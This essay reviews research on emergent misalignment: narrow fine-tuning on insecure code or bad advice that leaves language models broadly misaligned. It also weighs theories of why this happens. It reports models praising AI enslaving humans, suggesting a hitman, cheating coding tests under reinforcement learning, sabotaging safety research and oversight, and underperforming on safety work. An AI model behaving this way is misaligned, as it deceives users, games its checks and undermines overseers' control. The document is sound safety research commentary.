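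Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and received only code with a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks, so by the usual measure the fine-tuning had worked. But when asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it could answer that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who said she was fed up with her husband. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned the same way, about 50% of its answers were misaligned.

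Other training data helped to narrow down the cause.

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | Often misaligned |
| The same code, requested for a legitimate purpose such as a security class | Misalignment mostly gone |
| Secure code | No similar misalignment |
| Answers to harmful requests ("jailbreak" training) | No similar misalignment, though the model complies with harmful requests |
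| Number sequences with associations such as 666 and 911 | Misaligned, most often when the question has the format of the training data |

The code was the same in the first two rows, so its content alone cannot explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent the model infers from the assistant's replies leads to the broader change. They also found that misaligned answers were more common when they asked for answers formatted as Python code.

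These rates are difficult to measure. GPT-4o itself acted as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the researchers counted coherent answers with an alignment score below 30. In the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o had a rate of about 3% or less on 48 further questions chosen in advance. The researchers replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1 on those questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. The effect clearly exists, but a single percentage gives little information about its size.

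The effect does not depend on insecure code. Other groups produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, including models with as few as half a billion parameters.

### What researchers expected

Before publishing, the group gave researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible experimental outcomes, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans as saying that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans called this "a little survey" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and neither account gives numbers. Still, predictions collected in advance are much better evidence than the claims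 many people made on social media afterwards that they had expected the results.

Evans also told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* says the same about the field as a whole.

The same referee disagreed. Work from 2024 had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so the referee thought it unsurprising that narrow training can remove refusal everywhere. But loss of refusal does not explain the broad misalignment well, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while the jailbroken models complied with such requests and did not become broadly misaligned. The refusal result makes it more plausible that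 one internal change can affect many behaviours, but it does not imply that a model trained on insecure code will praise Nazis.

### Explanations after the fact

Fine-tuning may cause misalignment partly by undoing the safety training a model receives after pretraining, as an early explanation held, but this cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had received no safety training, also became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code but not on secure code. The base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task, and they warn that the exact rates are unreliable.

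Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the scores of misaligned models on two large sets of questions were correlated with those of the pretrained model. The average correlation was about 0.3, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between questions. They also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. Perceived malice cannot explain all of the effect if good answers can also cause some of it.

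A second group of explanations relies on features inside the network. Researchers at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger after training on insecure code and was active on unrelated questions. Other groups found a direction in the network's activity and reduced the misalignment by removing it. These experiments identify part of the mechanism, but researchers looked for such a feature only because they had already seen the behaviour.

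A third explanation is that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. A model could learn to write bad code and stay helpful everywhere else, or it could become a generally malicious assistant, and both solutions fit the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans suggests that the fine-tuning rewards malice in one domain and applies no opposing pressure anywhere else. He told 80,000 Hours that a model might learn the general solution because an assistant who is malicious only about Python would be a very strange character that hardly appears in the pretraining text, whereas characters who are bad in many ways are common.

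Experiments support this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others that found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. In their own experiments, misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell. They then tried to steer training towards a narrow solution with 29 different learning-rate schedules, but none gave better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Training kept producing solutions with the same fault, although many solutions are possible in principle.

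This was one model trained on one dataset, and all the schedules used the same training objective. Changing the data may be more effective. According to Betley and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. They also report that further training on a small number of harmless examples reduced it considerably.

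Even such repairs can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model returned to good behaviour after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so length and safety coincided in the data, like the two inputs in the example above. When they made the answers equally long, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice did misalign the model. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, but Rao and colleagues found this turn only in the first round of training.

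*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says the cause of the broad generalisation is still contested. Different groups have tested their explanations on different models and training setups, so the explanations are hard to compare.

### A small model that fits either outcome

The kernel picture of fine-tuning can reproduce the main result. Suppose that two features determine a model's tendency to give a harmful answer. One feature, with weight $w_g$, has the value 1 on every question. The other, with weight $w_c$, has the value $s$ on coding questions and 0 on all others. Fine-tuning on insecure code raises the tendency on coding questions from 0 to 1, so it requires $w_g+s\,w_c=1$. Starting from zero, gradient flow gives

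$$w_g = \frac{1}{1+s^2}, \qquad w_c = \frac{s}{1+s^2}$$

On a medical question, only the general feature is active, so the harmful tendency there is $1/(1+s^2)$.

| Strength of the coding feature, $s$ | Tendency on coding questions | Tendency on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.9 |

The model makes precise the idea that one solution requires a smaller change to the weights than another. When $s = 1/3$, the purely narrow solution needs a weight of 3 and the purely general one a weight of 1, so keeping the change small favours the general solution. The model also suggests why misalignment increases when a question has the format of the training data, since such a question shares more features with that data.

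But the equation would have fitted the opposite result just as well. If the fine-tuned GPT-4o had stayed helpful outside coding, we would have concluded that $s$ was large. To predict the outcome, someone would have had to measure $s$ first and know that the general feature becomes active when an assistant slips a flaw into a user's code, but not when the user has asked for one.

The other simple models have the same gap. Singular learning theory could describe the general solution as having a lower learning coefficient, and the quantization model could treat malice as a skill that the network already has and only needs to use more often. But neither model gives the coefficient or the list of skills in advance. The theorem on subliminal learning predicts that a student moves towards its teacher, but emergent misalignment can occur without a teacher that has the broad trait. I know of no simple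 model that predicted emergent misalignment, and those that fit it rely on quantities that researchers would have to infer from the result.

Some of these quantities may be measurable. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on each question, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Their predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. They fitted this relation to scores from models they had already fine-tuned. A stronger test would be to fit it on some training datasets and forecast the effect of a new one.

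### Reinforcement learning

Nearly all the models in the earlier sections assume a fixed set of training examples. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the language model attempts a task repeatedly and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, so the training data change as the model changes. Simon and colleagues list extending solvable models to reinforcement learning as an open question.

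A small example shows what difference this makes. Suppose a model can solve a coding task honestly or cheat, for instance by passing the tests without doing the work, and that cheating earns one more unit of reward. It cheats with probability $p$, and a single number $z$ controls this probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Gradient flow on the expected reward gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

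In reinforcement learning, a behaviour that the model rarely tries can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. If the model cheats in 1% of its attempts at the start, it takes 108 units of time to reach 50%, compared with 1,013 if it starts at 0.1%. With ordinary training on examples of cheating, the times are 5.6 and 7.9. A small difference in the starting rate can therefore determine whether the behaviour appears during a reinforcement learning run at all, and the rise is hard to predict from the average reward beforehand.

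Cheating of this kind can also lead to broader misalignment. Evans described to 80,000 Hours how researchers at Anthropic trained a Claude model with their usual reinforcement learning setup for coding, except that some tasks allowed cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding tasks. When the researchers used it to help with safety research in a real codebase, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. But the reply to reviewers in the review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* mentions an experiment at OpenAI in which training a model to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without causing broad misalignment. No model described so far explains when cheating leads to broad misalignment.

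In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse on safety research than on comparable work, and that this gap had grown during reinforcement learning. The company said it had not found the exact cause.

### Long interactions and meaning

A language model's loss is an average over single predictions, each made from text that someone else wrote. In a long task, the model continues from its own earlier output, so one mistake can affect everything that follows. Suppose two models each make a mistake in 1% of their steps, and any mistake ruins a 100-step task. A model whose mistakes are independent completes about 37% of its tasks, while one that makes all its mistakes in 1% of its tasks completes 99%. To forecast how a model will do on a long task, we therefore need to know how its errors depend on one another, which is one more reason loss is an unreliable guide to performance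 on particular tasks.

The simple models also leave out the meaning of what a network learns. Exchanging the words "therapist" and "hitman" everywhere in the training text would change the labels on the frequencies, correlations and eigenvalues but not their values, so every predicted loss curve would stay the same. A theory built on those quantities can predict how quickly a network will learn to recommend one or the other, but not which recommendation is dangerous. That information has to come from people, or from a study of how the network's features relate to the world.

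Simon and colleagues agree that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer important questions of meaning on its own. They expect it to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the features and algorithms inside trained networks.

### The dispute over learning mechanics

*Quick Paper Review* questions whether that is enough to justify the title *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Its author thinks Simon and colleagues make a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful, and raises three objections. Research on learning mechanics has so far mainly derived effects that were already known. Its one notable application is a set of rules for setting hyperparameters as models grow, which engineers could have found by experiment or with a simple toy model. Learning mechanics also does not aim to recover the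 algorithms inside any particular network, so it cannot be used to audit one.

The first objection is largely right, but there are exceptions. For example, Cagnetta and colleagues predicted scaling exponents, Adlam and Pennington predicted a second peak in test error, and Kunin and colleagues predicted the order in which networks learn periodic features. The tests of these predictions all used small models or artificial tasks, or took some of the inputs from measurements of trained networks.

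Work on hyperparameters partly supports the second objection. Theory produced hyperparameter transfer, a substantial practical result, but simpler rules later worked about as well. Simon and colleagues also point to new optimisers and to kernel methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. They call such results "local theories", theories of small parts of deep learning that are useful even though no theory yet covers a whole language model.

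Nobody disputes that the third objection is descriptively accurate. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They cite the *Nature* paper on emergent misalignment as an example of the psychology, which they place farthest from their own subject. On this view, failing to predict emergent misalignment does not count against learning mechanics, just as failing to predict a person's mood does not count against physics. But it does limit how useful the theory is to people who worry mainly about that kind of behaviour.

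One commenter on *Quick Paper Review* instead concludes that the missing explanation probably lies in the data, because theorists now understand a good deal about learning but still cannot say much about the strongest language models. We have no principled way to work out from the loss functions alone that writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, though this is obvious to people. Predicting emergent misalignment would likewise require knowing in advance that insecure code is close to bad medical advice and far from the same code in a security class.

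The reviewer replied that generalisation also depends on the learner, because a rock does not generalise however much data it is given. They added that if theories of learning have been of little use, we need a reason to expect more from a theory of data. Simon and colleagues had already written in their paper that both are necessary, and they list a theory of natural data among their open problems. The two-input example supports them. The data determine the line of possible solutions, and the network and its training determine the point on that line, so neither alone is enough to predict what happens after the flip.

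Simon and colleagues give two main reasons why their programme should help with safety. First, a technology that nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate, and a theory could identify the quantities that matter. Second, a theory could make interpretability more reliable by explaining how features form during training and by showing when the field's assumptions hold, such as the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity.

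There is little evidence yet for the second claim in large models. The correlation Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B was mostly a trend across the whole network, so an auditor could not have used it to decide which component to examine.
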